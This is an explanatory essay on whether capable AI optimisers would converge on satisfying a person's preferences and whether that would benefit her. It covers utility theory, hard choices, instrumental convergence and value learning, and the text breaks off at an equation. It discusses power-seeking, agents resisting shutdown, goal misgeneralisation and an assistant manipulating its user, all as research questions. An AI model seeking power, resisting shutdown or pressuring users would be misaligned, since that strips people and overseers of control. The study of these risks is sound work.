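# Would capable optimisers converge on one way of satisfying human values, and would it make lives go well?

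## What the question asks and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the field that studies how to make AI systems act on what people want or value. Much of it depends on whether "what people want" names one definite target. If so, very capable systems might all find that target and pursue it in much the same way, even if they were built very differently. Otherwise, two excellent systems could serve the same person and take her life in different directions. A further question is whether satisfying her wants would make her any better off. Decision theory (the formal study of choice), machine learning and moral philosophy each provide part of the answer.

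Ana, a made-up person, says she wants to finish a novel and stay close to her sister, who lives in another city. She also spends two hours a night on short videos and hasn't added a page to the novel since spring. Two very capable AI assistants receive the same record of her life (her messages, her calendar, her drafts, what she watched and for how long) and the same instruction to satisfy her preferences. Would they do the same things, and would those things be good for Ana?

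### Optimisers

Both assistants are optimisers. An optimiser is an agent or process that moves the world towards states that score higher on some goal, and a more capable one does so more fully. One sign of an optimiser is that it recovers when something disrupts its progress. If the goal is a finished novel, the assistant restores the draft from a backup when Ana's laptop dies, and finds the hours elsewhere when she loses her free Saturdays. Ana is sometimes an optimiser too, on the mornings when she plans a chapter.

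Some researchers use the word more narrowly. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective the system itself represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser in this sense, because the search through possible designs was done by the person who designed it. The wider sense suits a question about Ana, because what happens to her depends on what the assistants bring about, whatever goes on inside them.

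Under the narrower definition, though, a system can pursue a different goal from the one engineers trained it to pursue. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may head for the doors or for the red objects, since both goals fitted the training equally well. So even if Ana's two assistants received the same instruction, they may not share a goal.

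### What Ana prefers

A preference ranks one option over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to someone, and comparative because calling one thing good does not rank it against anything else. For example, Ana can think videos are pleasant and novels are worthwhile without having decided which she prefers at ten in the evening.

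An assistant could look for Ana's preferences in what she chooses, what she says, or what she would think after reflection. Her choices show her revealed preferences. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, with no reference to mental states. By that standard, Ana prefers two hours of videos to two hours of writing, because she has chosen the videos almost every night this year. Her stated preference is the opposite, since she says the novel comes first.

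Reflective preferences are harder to identify. In the philosopher Richard Arneson's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, they are what a person would prefer after thorough deliberation, with all the relevant information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. Nobody, including Ana, knows what she would prefer under those conditions, and there is no easy way to work it out from her actual preferences and circumstances. She might clearly prefer the novel, or she might admit that she mostly likes telling people about it and give the time to her sister.

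The more accessible kinds of evidence have gaps too. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), points out that choices are a reliable guide only to situations people actually face, which leaves out rare and important ones such as emergencies. If Ana's sister has never been seriously ill, the record of Ana's choices includes no evening when she had to choose between going to the hospital and doing something else. An assistant can treat Ana's statements as reports on her own mind or as one more piece of behaviour, something she does when people ask her about novels, and each gives it a different reason to believe her.

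"Satisfy her preferences" is therefore a much less specific instruction than it looks. Gabriel distinguishes six things that an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, her intentions, her revealed preferences, the preferences she would have if rational and informed, her wellbeing, and moral values. These can easily differ. An assistant that took "finish a novel" literally could write the remaining chapters overnight, which is surely not what Ana intended.

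### Putting numbers on a ranking

Formal work usually replaces a ranking with a utility function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes in which preferred outcomes get higher numbers:

$$A \succ B \text{ if and only if } u(A) > u(B)$$

The left-hand side means that the person prefers A to B. Suppose Ana ranks a finished novel (N) above a weekly visit to her sister (S), and the visit above nightly videos (V). The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1, because so far only the order matters.

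Decision theorists use gambles to measure how much more Ana prefers one thing to another, a method that Frank Ramsey pioneered and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined in 1944. Suppose Ana is indifferent between S for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of N and a 40% chance of V. If we set u(N) at 1 and u(V) at 0, then u(S) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, but we can now compare differences. The step from V to S is one and a half times the step from S to N. These numbers represent only Ana's preferences, not her pleasure, which is what economists once meant by "utility".

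Ana may well have no utility function. She can have one only if her preferences are complete (given any two options, she prefers one or ranks them equally) and transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C). Real people break both conditions. Ana might pick writing over a phone call to her sister out of pride, the call over videos because it is warmer, and videos over writing because she is tired. A utility function for these preferences would need u(writing) > u(call) > u(videos) > u(writing), which is impossible.

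Incompleteness causes more trouble for the two assistants. Suppose Ana cannot rank the novel against her sister. She may have a settled ranking that she has not yet discovered, which more thought or better information would reveal. Or she might be able to reach any of several rankings, and nothing about her now determines which. Or the two goods may be so different that she could never rank them. An assistant that needs a complete ranking has to fill the gap, and unless Ana has an undiscovered ranking, two assistants can fill it differently without either misreading her.

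### How well it goes for her

Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines it as what is ultimately good for someone, excluding things that are useful only as means. Ana's desk is useful to her, while her closeness to her sister may be good for her in itself. Philosophers disagree about whether wellbeing consists of pleasure, satisfied desires or a list of goods, but they generally distinguish it from moral goodness and from a passing feeling of contentment. If Ana gives up a year of writing to nurse her sister, she may act admirably, but it is still an open question whether the year was good for her. She can also be content with her phone at eleven at night during a year that is going badly.

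Satisfying people's preferences may not make their lives go better, partly because people want things that are not about themselves. Ana might want her sister's business to succeed, and might give up money and sleep for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that preference cannot be strongly linked to both choice and welfare. If "Ana's preferences" means everything that moves her to act, satisfying them need not benefit her. But if it means only her concern for her own life, her preferences no longer explain what she does.

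### What "converge" could mean

"Would the assistants converge?" runs together several questions, which need different evidence.

- Given the same goal, do they choose the same strategy or reach the same outcome? This is convergence of action. Both might put the finished novel first, and one might guard her mornings while the other talks her employer into a sabbatical. (Instrumental convergence is a different claim, that agents with very different final goals will tend to want some of the same means.)
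- Given the same evidence about Ana, do they infer the same goal? This is convergence of learning. Two hours of videos could be a taste, or exhaustion, or dread of a blank page.
- Given nearly the same goal, do they produce nearly the same result? Value fragility is the claim that they would not: strong optimisation for slightly different values would yield outcomes that the original values rank very low. Let one assistant aim at a novel Ana is proud of, and the other at a novel she approves for publication. With modest abilities both would nag her to write. A vastly more capable version of the second could produce the book itself and wear her down until she approved it.
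- Given different starting values, do people or agents come to share values after fuller information and thought? This is convergence on reflection. Ana's sister thinks novels are vanity. Perhaps years of honest discussion would bring the two women together, and perhaps each would only become clearer about where she stands.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The assistants could infer different goals, one the novel and the other the sister, and still both begin by freeing Ana's evenings. They could also infer the same goal but choose different plans because her ranking leaves two tied. All human beings might agree after enough reflection, and a small error in copying their shared values into a machine might still ruin the outcome. Or people might never agree, but their ideal futures could largely coexist.

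### Agreement is not benefit

Whether the result is good for Ana is a further question. Suppose both assistants take their instruction to mean satisfying her revealed preferences. Both conclude that she wants videos and find her better ones, and by winter she watches for four hours a night. The assistants agree in every detail, and on that reading of the instruction they have also succeeded. Gabriel gives several reasons why people choose what harms them. They may not know the effect, may be addicted, or may discount the future so steeply that tonight outweighs the rest of the year. None of these would make the assistants disagree, because both would infer what she wants from the same choices.

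Suppose the two assistants act differently. One keeps Ana's mornings free for writing, and she finishes her novel. The other finds her a job in her sister's city, where the two of them have dinner every Sunday, but the novel stays unfinished. Either life could go well for Ana. If her preferences don't rank the novel against time with her sister, they don't make one assistant right and the other wrong.

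Agreement between the assistants is sometimes a sign that they have got something right. Agreement is the strongest evidence when the parties would go wrong for different reasons, but these two have read the same record under the same instruction. If that record leaves out how Ana feels the next morning, both will go wrong, probably in the same direction.

### Capability and goals

The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal (a goal it pursues for its own sake), however intelligent or unintelligent it is. If so, an assistant could be clever enough to see what is good for Ana and still not want it for her. The thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible. It does not settle what two systems will do with a goal they share, infer from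 the same evidence or get slightly wrong, so it leaves the questions about Ana open.

"Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any suffering he will undergo on a future Tuesday. Even if he is irrational, he could still be a superb planner, which is all the thesis needs. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also says that the thesis is about logical possibility and does not imply that it would be easy to give a system a chosen goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws the practical lesson that successfully training a very capable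 system does not guarantee that it cares about human welfare, or about any other particular thing.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the thesis assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved together with an organism's needs, so what the organism learns depends on what it must have to survive and flourish. That may be a good account of how animals became intelligent, and a reason to doubt that every possible pairing of intelligence and values is equally likely to occur. But it gives Ana little comfort, because values that evolve this way are tied to the organism's own survival and flourishing, and the argument would need a further step to show that such a mind would care about hers.

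Capable systems can still be predictable if the thesis is true. Bostrom notes that if designers manage to give an agent a stable goal, they can predict that it will pursue that goal, and that it will do so more resourcefully the more intelligent it is. But someone who knows that both assistants will try to get Ana's novel finished still does not know which of the many routes each will take.

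## Whether two optimisers with the same goal act alike

Even if both assistants had the same utility function, and it correctly captured what Ana wants, they could fill her week differently. Whether they do depends largely on the function's shape.

"The same function" has to mean the same ranking of how Ana's life goes. The AI researcher Alexander Turner imagines two agents whose reward functions are identical on paper, but who compete because each is rewarded only for the coffee it drinks itself. If each assistant scored only the help it gave Ana itself, the two could similarly compete for control of her calendar. We therefore assume that both care about where her hours go, whoever arranges them.

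### One best plan, or several

Ana has 10 free hours a week. She gives n of them to the novel and s to her sister. If every hour counts the same, her utility is

$$u(n, s) = n + s$$

and all 11 whole-hour splits, from 10 and 0 to 0 and 10, tie at 10. One assistant could keep her at her desk all week while the other sent her to her sister's, and both would have done the job perfectly.

More plausibly, the first hour with her sister is worth more to Ana than the tenth. Square roots are a simple way to write that down:

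$$u(n, s) = \sqrt{n} + \sqrt{s}$$

Now 5 and 5 scores about 4.47, while 10 and 0 scores 3.16. Every other split scores lower than 5 and 5, so two assistants that both find the best split must choose the same one.

The general result is that there is at most one best option if the utility function is strictly concave and the feasible set (the options open to the agent) is convex. A set is convex if every mixture of two options in it is also in it. A function is strictly concave if, for any two different options x and y and any t between 0 and 1,

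$$u(tx + (1-t)y) > t\,u(x) + (1-t)\,u(y)$$

A mixture of two different plans scores more than the average of their scores. If two different plans tied for best, a half-and-half mixture of them would be feasible and would score more than either, so neither would be best.

Ties can return when schedules must use whole hours, because whole-hour schedules are not a convex set. If Ana has only 9 hours, splitting them 4 and 5 scores 4.236, the same as 5 and 4. If she could split an hour, 4.5 each would score higher, at 4.243. There can also be a single best split without strict concavity. If value were just the sum of the hours, with each hour on the novel counting double, the only best split of 10 hours would be 10 and 0.

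Even when one split is best, there may be many ways to carry it out. The function depends only on how many hours Ana spends on each activity, not on when they fall. If her 10 free hours are scattered through the week, there are 252 ways to pick five of them for the novel. One assistant could put the novel in exactly the hours that the other gives to her sister, and both schedules would score the same.

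### What still separates agents with one goal

A utility function ranks outcomes, but the assistants have to choose actions, so they also need beliefs about what each action will lead to. Suppose one assistant expects an hour at the desk to produce an hour's progress on the novel. The other looks at the months since spring and expects a quarter of that. The second assistant therefore maximises √(n/4) + √s, and its best split is 2 hours for the novel and 8 for the sister. More evidence might bring their estimates closer, as long as they don't interpret it differently.

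Limited computation matters most when the best options score almost the same. A split of 6 and 4 scores 4.45, only half a per cent below the best, so an assistant that stops searching once it is within 1% of the top could settle on 4 and 6, 5 and 5, or 6 and 4. More capable assistants should differ less for this reason. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, says that two very strong chess engines are more likely than two weak ones to solve a problem that humans can solve in the same way, because weak engines have quirks.

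That holds best for problems with one clear solution, and chess openings don't always have one. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) compares four versions of AlphaZero, a chess program that learns by playing itself, each trained from a different random starting point. In the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, each version settled on one of two main replies, the Berlin defence or the more traditional 3...a6. In theory the two are about equally good, so chance in training seems to have decided which one each version preferred. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), researchers trained a group of AlphaZero players to play differently from one another. In eight popular opening positions the players chose different moves, all of which grandmasters play at the highest level. The experiment shows that a position can have several good moves, but it can't show that players would diverge without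 being rewarded for it.

Attitudes to risk are a less obvious case, because a utility function built from gambles already includes them. On the scale from the previous section, the finished novel is worth 1 to Ana, the weekly visit 0.6 and the videos 0. The assistants might have to choose between a certain visit and a gamble with a 70% chance of the novel and a 30% chance of the videos. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.7, so any assistant that maximises expected utility takes it. An assistant with a more cautious rule, such as squaring the chance of the better outcome, would value the gamble at 0.49 and choose the visit. The assistants could also differ if they shared only Ana's order of preference and assigned different numbers to the outcomes. A 40% chance of the novel, with the videos otherwise, is better than a certain visit if the novel, visit and videos are worth 100, 2 and 1,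 but not if they are worth 3, 2 and 1.

Finally, the best action may depend on what someone else does. Suppose Ana's sister also has an assistant, with the same utility function as Ana's, and each assistant must keep one day free without hearing from the other. A Saturday together is worth 2, a Sunday together 1, and mismatched days 0. Both keeping Saturday is an equilibrium, meaning that neither assistant could do better by changing its choice alone, but so is both keeping Sunday. If each expects the other to keep Sunday, then Sunday is the right choice for each, and the sisters get the worse day. A single message between the assistants would fix this, but greater skill at maximising would not by itself, because each is already making its best response to what it expects.

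### When neither good outranks the other

So far Ana has had a utility function. If she can't rank hours for the novel against hours for her sister, she doesn't have one, and an assistant can only rule out the dominated splits unless it adds a judgement of its own. One split dominates another if it gives at least as much of both goods and more of one, so a split of 6 and 4 hours dominates a split of 6 and 3. Every split that uses all 10 hours is undominated, because Ana can gain an hour of one good only by losing an hour of the other.

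These are the same 11 splits that tied under u = n + s, but Ana's attitude to them is different. *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, by the philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025), uses a standard test to distinguish the two cases. Suppose Ana is choosing between 8 and 2 and 2 and 8, and the first split gains ten minutes of writing. If she valued the original splits exactly equally, she must now prefer the improved one. If she still has no preference, the originals were never equal, and Wang calls them incommensurable. The classic example is Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis with the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Telling him that he would be slightly more useful as a soldier would not have settled his choice.

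Wang argues that standard optimisation methods can't detect this. The most common method gives each objective a weight and adds up the results. A self-driving car's planner, for instance, combines safety, comfort and progress into one number, using weights that engineers tune on test scenarios. Comparing options by a single number always yields a winner or a tie. The alternative is to list every undominated option (the "Pareto front") and stop there, as researchers did when they simulated hundreds of rules for sharing out donated livers and left policymakers to choose among the best. But two options can both be undominated even when the choice between them is easy, as with preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, if cake is one of the objectives.

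The choice of weights can determine which split Ana gets. If engineers give one assistant 2√n + √s, it will choose 8 and 2. If they give the other √n + 2√s, it will choose 2 and 8. Nothing in Ana's preferences favours either set of weights. Wang suggests, without testing it, that an agent could hold several such functions at once and count an option as better only when every function scores it higher. Using these two functions rules out 10 and 0, because both score 8 and 2 higher. The seven splits from 2 and 8 to 8 and 2 remain, and the agent would report a hard choice among them. Two assistants built this way could agree completely about which choices are hard but still have no common answer to them.

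### Options on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang gives a more specific account of hard choices in *Human in the Loop!*. She thinks two options can be "on a par", meaning that a person can compare them, yet neither is better and they are not equally good. Typically each is better in some respects, and they are similar in overall value. Most AI systems leave no room for parity. According to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, they assume that one of two options must be better than the other, worse, or equal to it, which Chang calls the trichotomy assumption.

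Parity also changes what a chooser may do. If Ana couldn't compare the novel with her sister at all, or were merely uncertain how they compared, Chang would let her toss a coin. But Chang holds that two options being on a par never makes a coin toss permissible. Ana can instead commit or drift, terms Chang used in a talk reported in the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*. She commits by putting her very self behind some feature of an option, which makes that option more valuable. If she chooses an option without doing that, she drifts.

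If Chang is right, a maximising assistant can go wrong even when it picks a split Ana would have been happy with. Before she commits, there is no best answer, and an assistant that announces one is treating the question as settled when she has yet to settle it. Two assistants that both announced 5 and 5 would make the same mistake. Chang therefore wants machines to recognise when a choice is hard and bring in a person.

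Wang thinks this is too demanding. Tossing a coin to choose between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona seems fine, and a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be useless and dangerous. Ana's case is awkward because whether she writes or phones her sister on one Tuesday hardly matters, but the same choice repeated over a few years decides whether she writes a novel.

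Defenders of maximising can reply that any choice can be represented as maximising something, since we can assign 1 to whatever option an assistant picks and 0 to everything else. This is correct but of little use, because numbers assigned after a choice don't predict the next one. It also makes "same function, same choice" true by definition, because assistants that choose differently are assigned different functions. Ana's choice also doesn't show how she arrived at it. As Wang points out, someone who goes to Lisbon may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking it over.

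A better version of the reply requires one function that fits all of a person's choices. But such a function exists only if the person's preferences are complete, which Chang and Wang deny.

### Different goals, similar means

Now suppose one assistant cares only about the novel and the other only about the sister. They may still begin in much the same way. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One is survival, since an agent that still exists can do more for its goal. Another is keeping that goal, though Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals to become a partner others can trust.

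Arbital illustrates the thesis with a traveller who finds a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. She doesn't know what it is for, but she can guess that somebody built it, because moving energy efficiently helps with almost any large project. The best plans for making paperclips and for making diamonds would differ in detail, but both would include moving energy efficiently.

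The thesis works better for broad strategies than for narrow ones. "Acquire resources" is a good candidate for a strategy that many optimisers would share, but "mine them with pickaxes" probably isn't, because another method is likely to work better. A strategy has to beat the available alternatives, not just doing nothing. Paying $20,000 for a flight to San Francisco would get a traveller there, but so would paying $400. The thesis also doesn't cover every goal. Someone who treasures a particular oak won't cut it down, even if the wood would be useful for many other goals.

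Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in 2021. In a simplified version, an agent can shut down, which leaves it in one state for good, or stay on and settle in any of three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to these four states. The shutdown state has the highest value in 6 of them. In the other 18, an agent that cares enough about the long run does best by staying on.

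Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture goes further, holding that goals not aligned with ours tend to have optimal plans that lead to catastrophe, because gaining power is so useful for those goals. Turner defines a catastrophe as an event that destroys someone's ability to get what they want. An asteroid strike would be a catastrophe for almost everybody. Turner reasons that people can probably still make the future good as long as they control it, and that an agent's realistic motive for taking control from them is to use it for its own goal. The conjecture allows for exceptions, such as a goal that an agent achieves best by doing nothing. Turner has since rejected one of its assumptions, that a reward function specifies a trained system's goal, which weakens the conjecture's connection to the systems people train.

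### Useful does not mean pursued

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that arguments of this kind conflate three claims. The first is that certain things, such as money or power, would help with a wide range of goals. The second, which is stronger, is that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. The third is stronger still, and the argument for catastrophe depends on it: these agents would pursue those things far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad grants that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people and the rule of law.

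Thorstad objects to Turner's theorem because counting value functions doesn't show how likely an agent is to have one of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more bad rearrangements, but that doesn't make him any more likely to have turned out bad. He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. By the theorem's way of counting, if Dreamland is big enough, most goals would now favour entering it. If a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is just a larger version of shutdown, then the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

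An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), reports a related result by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. Gallow finds that, if we assume little about an agent's designers, only a few means are convergent: keeping options open, keeping one's present goals and leaving less to chance. None of these amounts to disempowering anyone, although an agent might sometimes have to disempower others to keep its options open.

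The bank example is persuasive about agents that value many things, but much less so about a pure maximiser with a short list of values. If the assistants' function is only √n + √s, it gives no weight to Ana's employer, and no term counts against taking the employer's money to buy her more free time. Thorstad would reply that advanced systems are unlikely to have such crude goals. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is good evidence that the model could recognise the reasons, but only weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do if it had the means to act. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on how much of what people care about is included in the function. Turner's theorem, which covers every way of shuffling the values, does not address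 that question.

### Shared means, separate ends

Even if instrumental convergence is largely right, it gives no reason to think that agents want the same things. In Arbital's example, everyone on a plane has a ticket because they wanted to get somewhere, not because they have a drive to buy tickets. An agent likewise seeks resources as a means to its goal, and will stop seeking them whenever another route serves that goal better. A paperclip maximiser and a system devoted to a flourishing civilisation would both gather matter and energy, but would use them very differently.

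The assistant that cares only about the novel and the one that cares only about the sister might therefore look identical for months, because both would free Ana's evenings and build up her savings. Their agreement about means would also give them a reason to conflict, since both would want the same 10 hours.

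## Whether two learners with the same evidence infer the same goal

So far the assistants have started with a utility function. In practice nobody could write Ana's down, so each assistant would have to infer it from her messages, her calendar, her drafts and the hours she spends on videos. Methods for doing this are called value learning. Two good learners should both find Ana's goal if the evidence fits only one, but if it fits several equally well, their conclusions will depend on their initial assumptions.

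### How a system infers a goal

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. It searches for the policy (a rule for what to do in every situation) that earns the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts with a policy and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

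The learner first describes the situations Ana can be in, what she can do in each and where that leads. It then needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how her actions depend on her rewards. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, on which she picks better options more often than worse ones, but not every time:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward Ana can expect if she takes action a in situation s and chooses as well as possible afterwards. β measures how reliably she picks the better option. The learner then looks for the rewards that make her recorded actions most likely.

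Suppose that at ten in the evening Ana watches videos nine times out of ten and otherwise phones her sister. The odds are 9 to 1, so under the model she values the videos more than the call by (ln 9)/β, which is about 2.2 if β is 1 and 1.1 if β is 2. Two assistants that differ only in how reliable they think Ana is will infer preferences of different strengths from the same evenings.

Economists use a closely related method, dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields arrived at much the same equations. In the economists' version, Ana always takes her best option and looks erratic only because an observer can't see everything she knows. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million trips on Google Maps to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety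 and scenery, and it improved route quality by 16 to 24%. A reward function is more useful here than a copy of the travellers' behaviour because it can also rank routes that nobody in the data took.

A learner can also ask. It might show Ana sketches of two weeks, one with writing and one with videos, and record which she prefers. Developers train language models on human choices between answers in a similar way. The usual model is again Boltzmann's, with G as the total reward of each week:

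$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{\beta G(A)}}{e^{\beta G(A)} + e^{\beta G(B)}}$$

The learner can infer more about Ana's preferences if her choices vary. If she picks the writing week every time, the learner can infer only that she ranks it higher. If she picks it three times out of four, the model scores it about 1.1 higher (with β at 1). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with unlimited data, such noisy comparisons reveal the sizes of the gaps between options, while perfectly consistent ones reveal only their order. The result depends heavily on her inconsistency having exactly the mathematical form the model assumes.

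In an assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised in 2016, a person and an AI system share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is, so the system has to act while uncertain about its goal. Suppose an assistant is 60% sure that Ana wants her evenings for the novel and 40% sure that she wants them for videos. A right guess is worth 10 to her, a wrong one is worth 0, and interrupting her to ask subtracts 1. Acting on the likelier guess is worth 6 on average, while asking first is worth 9 if her answer is accurate. Once the assistant is 95% sure, guessing is worth 9.5, so it stops asking. The assistant doesn't have to be programmed to ask, but like the other methods, it needs a model of how Ana's answers relate to what she wants.

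### Narrow and ambitious value learning

Narrow value learning aims to find out what someone wants in a particular task, such as which route Ana likes to take to work. Ambitious value learning, as *What is ambitious value learning?* defines it, aims to find an explicit utility function that captures what people care about, so that a system maximising it could do better for them than they could for themselves.

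That last part makes the problem much harder, because an assistant designed to improve Ana's evenings, rather than just imitate them, has to determine whether the videos are a mistake.

The essay assumes unlimited computing power and data, including the ability to put a person such as Ana in simulated worlds with false memories and see what she does. One reader objected that somebody with a different past may be a different person with different values, so the experiment wouldn't reveal Ana's. Another suggested starting with Ana as she is now, with her real memories, and adding new experiences. Even then, what she came to want might depend on the order of those experiences.

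### Three explanations of the same evenings

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, start by giving the learner every advantage. It already knows what Ana would do in every situation, so it can predict her perfectly, and watching her for longer would teach it nothing. They then split the source of her behaviour into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is the procedure, with all its biases, that turns her rewards into a policy π. The learner sees only π and has to find a pair that fits:

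$$p(R) = \pi$$

Their basic theorem is that for any reward function at all, some planner makes the pair fit. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore R and produce π regardless. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Three simple pairs fit Ana's evenings:

| Explanation | Reward for videos | Reward for writing | How Ana chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
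| Taste | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward | Watches videos |
| Mistake | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward | Watches videos |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | Watches at ten, whatever the rewards | Watches videos |

An assistant that infers a person watches videos because they like them will look for better ones. One that infers the watching is a mistake will block the videos, and one that infers it is a habit has no reason to do either.

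Scientists faced with many theories that fit the data usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simplicity doesn't help here. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Any pair that fits determines Ana's whole policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The programs for the three pairs in the table are barely longer than that, so all three pairs are among the simplest available. The taste explanation, for example, needs only her policy and the instruction "reward whatever she does".

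A sensible account of Ana would be longer, because it has to include when her judgement fails and by how much. Perhaps she cares about the novel, enjoys the first twenty minutes of videos, decides well over breakfast, and can't stop once she is tired. Real biases are this detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A learner that prefers the shortest program will leave these details out.

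A learner can't even use simplicity to tell whether Ana wants something or wants to avoid it. If a planner and a set of rewards fit her behaviour, they still fit when the sign of every reward is reversed and the planner picks the worst option instead of the best. The new program is about as long as the old one. Ana might visit her sister because she loves her, or because she can't bear her sister and always does what she likes least.

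Some parts of the argument are more secure than others. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits the evidence. Their claim that the silly pairs are among the simplest depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the right answer was the shortest. They argue, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is complicated, partly because people disagree about what is rational. For example, people gave different answers when researchers asked them about a famous pair of gambles called the Allais paradox, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

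Yet people judge what others want all the time, and often agree. If Ana yawned through two hours of clips and then complained about it, most of her friends would tell her to go to bed. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as a lapse, and that people could not have learned these from observation alone. Two assistants with the same assumptions might agree about Ana as readily as her friends do.

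### What would tell them apart

Suppose Ana chooses well at breakfast. An assistant could then offer her an app that blocks videos after ten at night. If she watches them because she likes them, she will refuse. If watching them is a mistake, she will accept. If it is only a habit, she may not care either way, and leaving her phone in the kitchen might be enough to end it. The assistant can learn from her answer only if we assume she chooses well at breakfast, because otherwise her refusal could be another mistake.

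It is hard to find an assumption that is true. In the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, one proposal amounts to trusting what people say about how they want their lives to go, even if they are wrong about everything else. The person who proposed this then admitted to being almost certainly wrong about how they want their own life to go.

A learner could look at how Ana decides as well as what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. She holds a full house, he is playing confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that his hand is better. If her mind were a short program, we could check whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But brains have no labelled parts,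 and even in the program we would have to know that the part labelled "chance of winning" really stood for that.

Another option is to intervene. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who repeatedly chooses among options and updates her beliefs as she sees how they turn out, while an AI system sees only her choices. Suppose videos leave one such user, Ana, content on 40% of the nights she watches them, but she registers 80% of the good nights and 30% of the bad ones as good. She will act as if videos worked on 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 50% of nights. Now imagine an unbiased Ana in a world where every option works as often as it seems to the biased Ana. Biechy and colleagues prove that both Anas would make the same choices with the same probabilities, however long the AI system watched, so no test based on choices alone could tell them apart better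 than a coin toss.

Confirmation bias is easier to detect because it grows with Ana's confidence that she will enjoy the videos. An AI assistant could make the videos disappointing for several nights in a row. Ana would give up on them if she were unbiased, but carry on if she had strong confirmation bias. If she starts out confident enough, a finite number of bad nights will distinguish these cases with any desired reliability, and Biechy and colleagues give a formula for a sufficient number. The same test can fail for a bias that does not depend on her expectations. Even when it works, it shows whether Ana misjudges her evenings, not what she wants from them, and the assistant has to spoil several evenings to run it.

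The limit on passive watching is quite general. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds that would produce exactly the same record of a person but call for different actions. A method that uses only the record must behave the same way in both, so its chances of being right in the two worlds can't add up to more than one. In at least one world, it will be wrong at least half the time. A longer record of the same kind doesn't help, but reliable statements from the person can, as can interventions or good reasons to rule out one of the worlds.

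### What stays open when she chooses well

Suppose Ana really is Boltzmann-rational and both assistants know it. Her rewards may still be only partially identifiable, meaning that more than one reward function would produce the same behaviour, however much of it a learner saw. The best-known case is potential shaping:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

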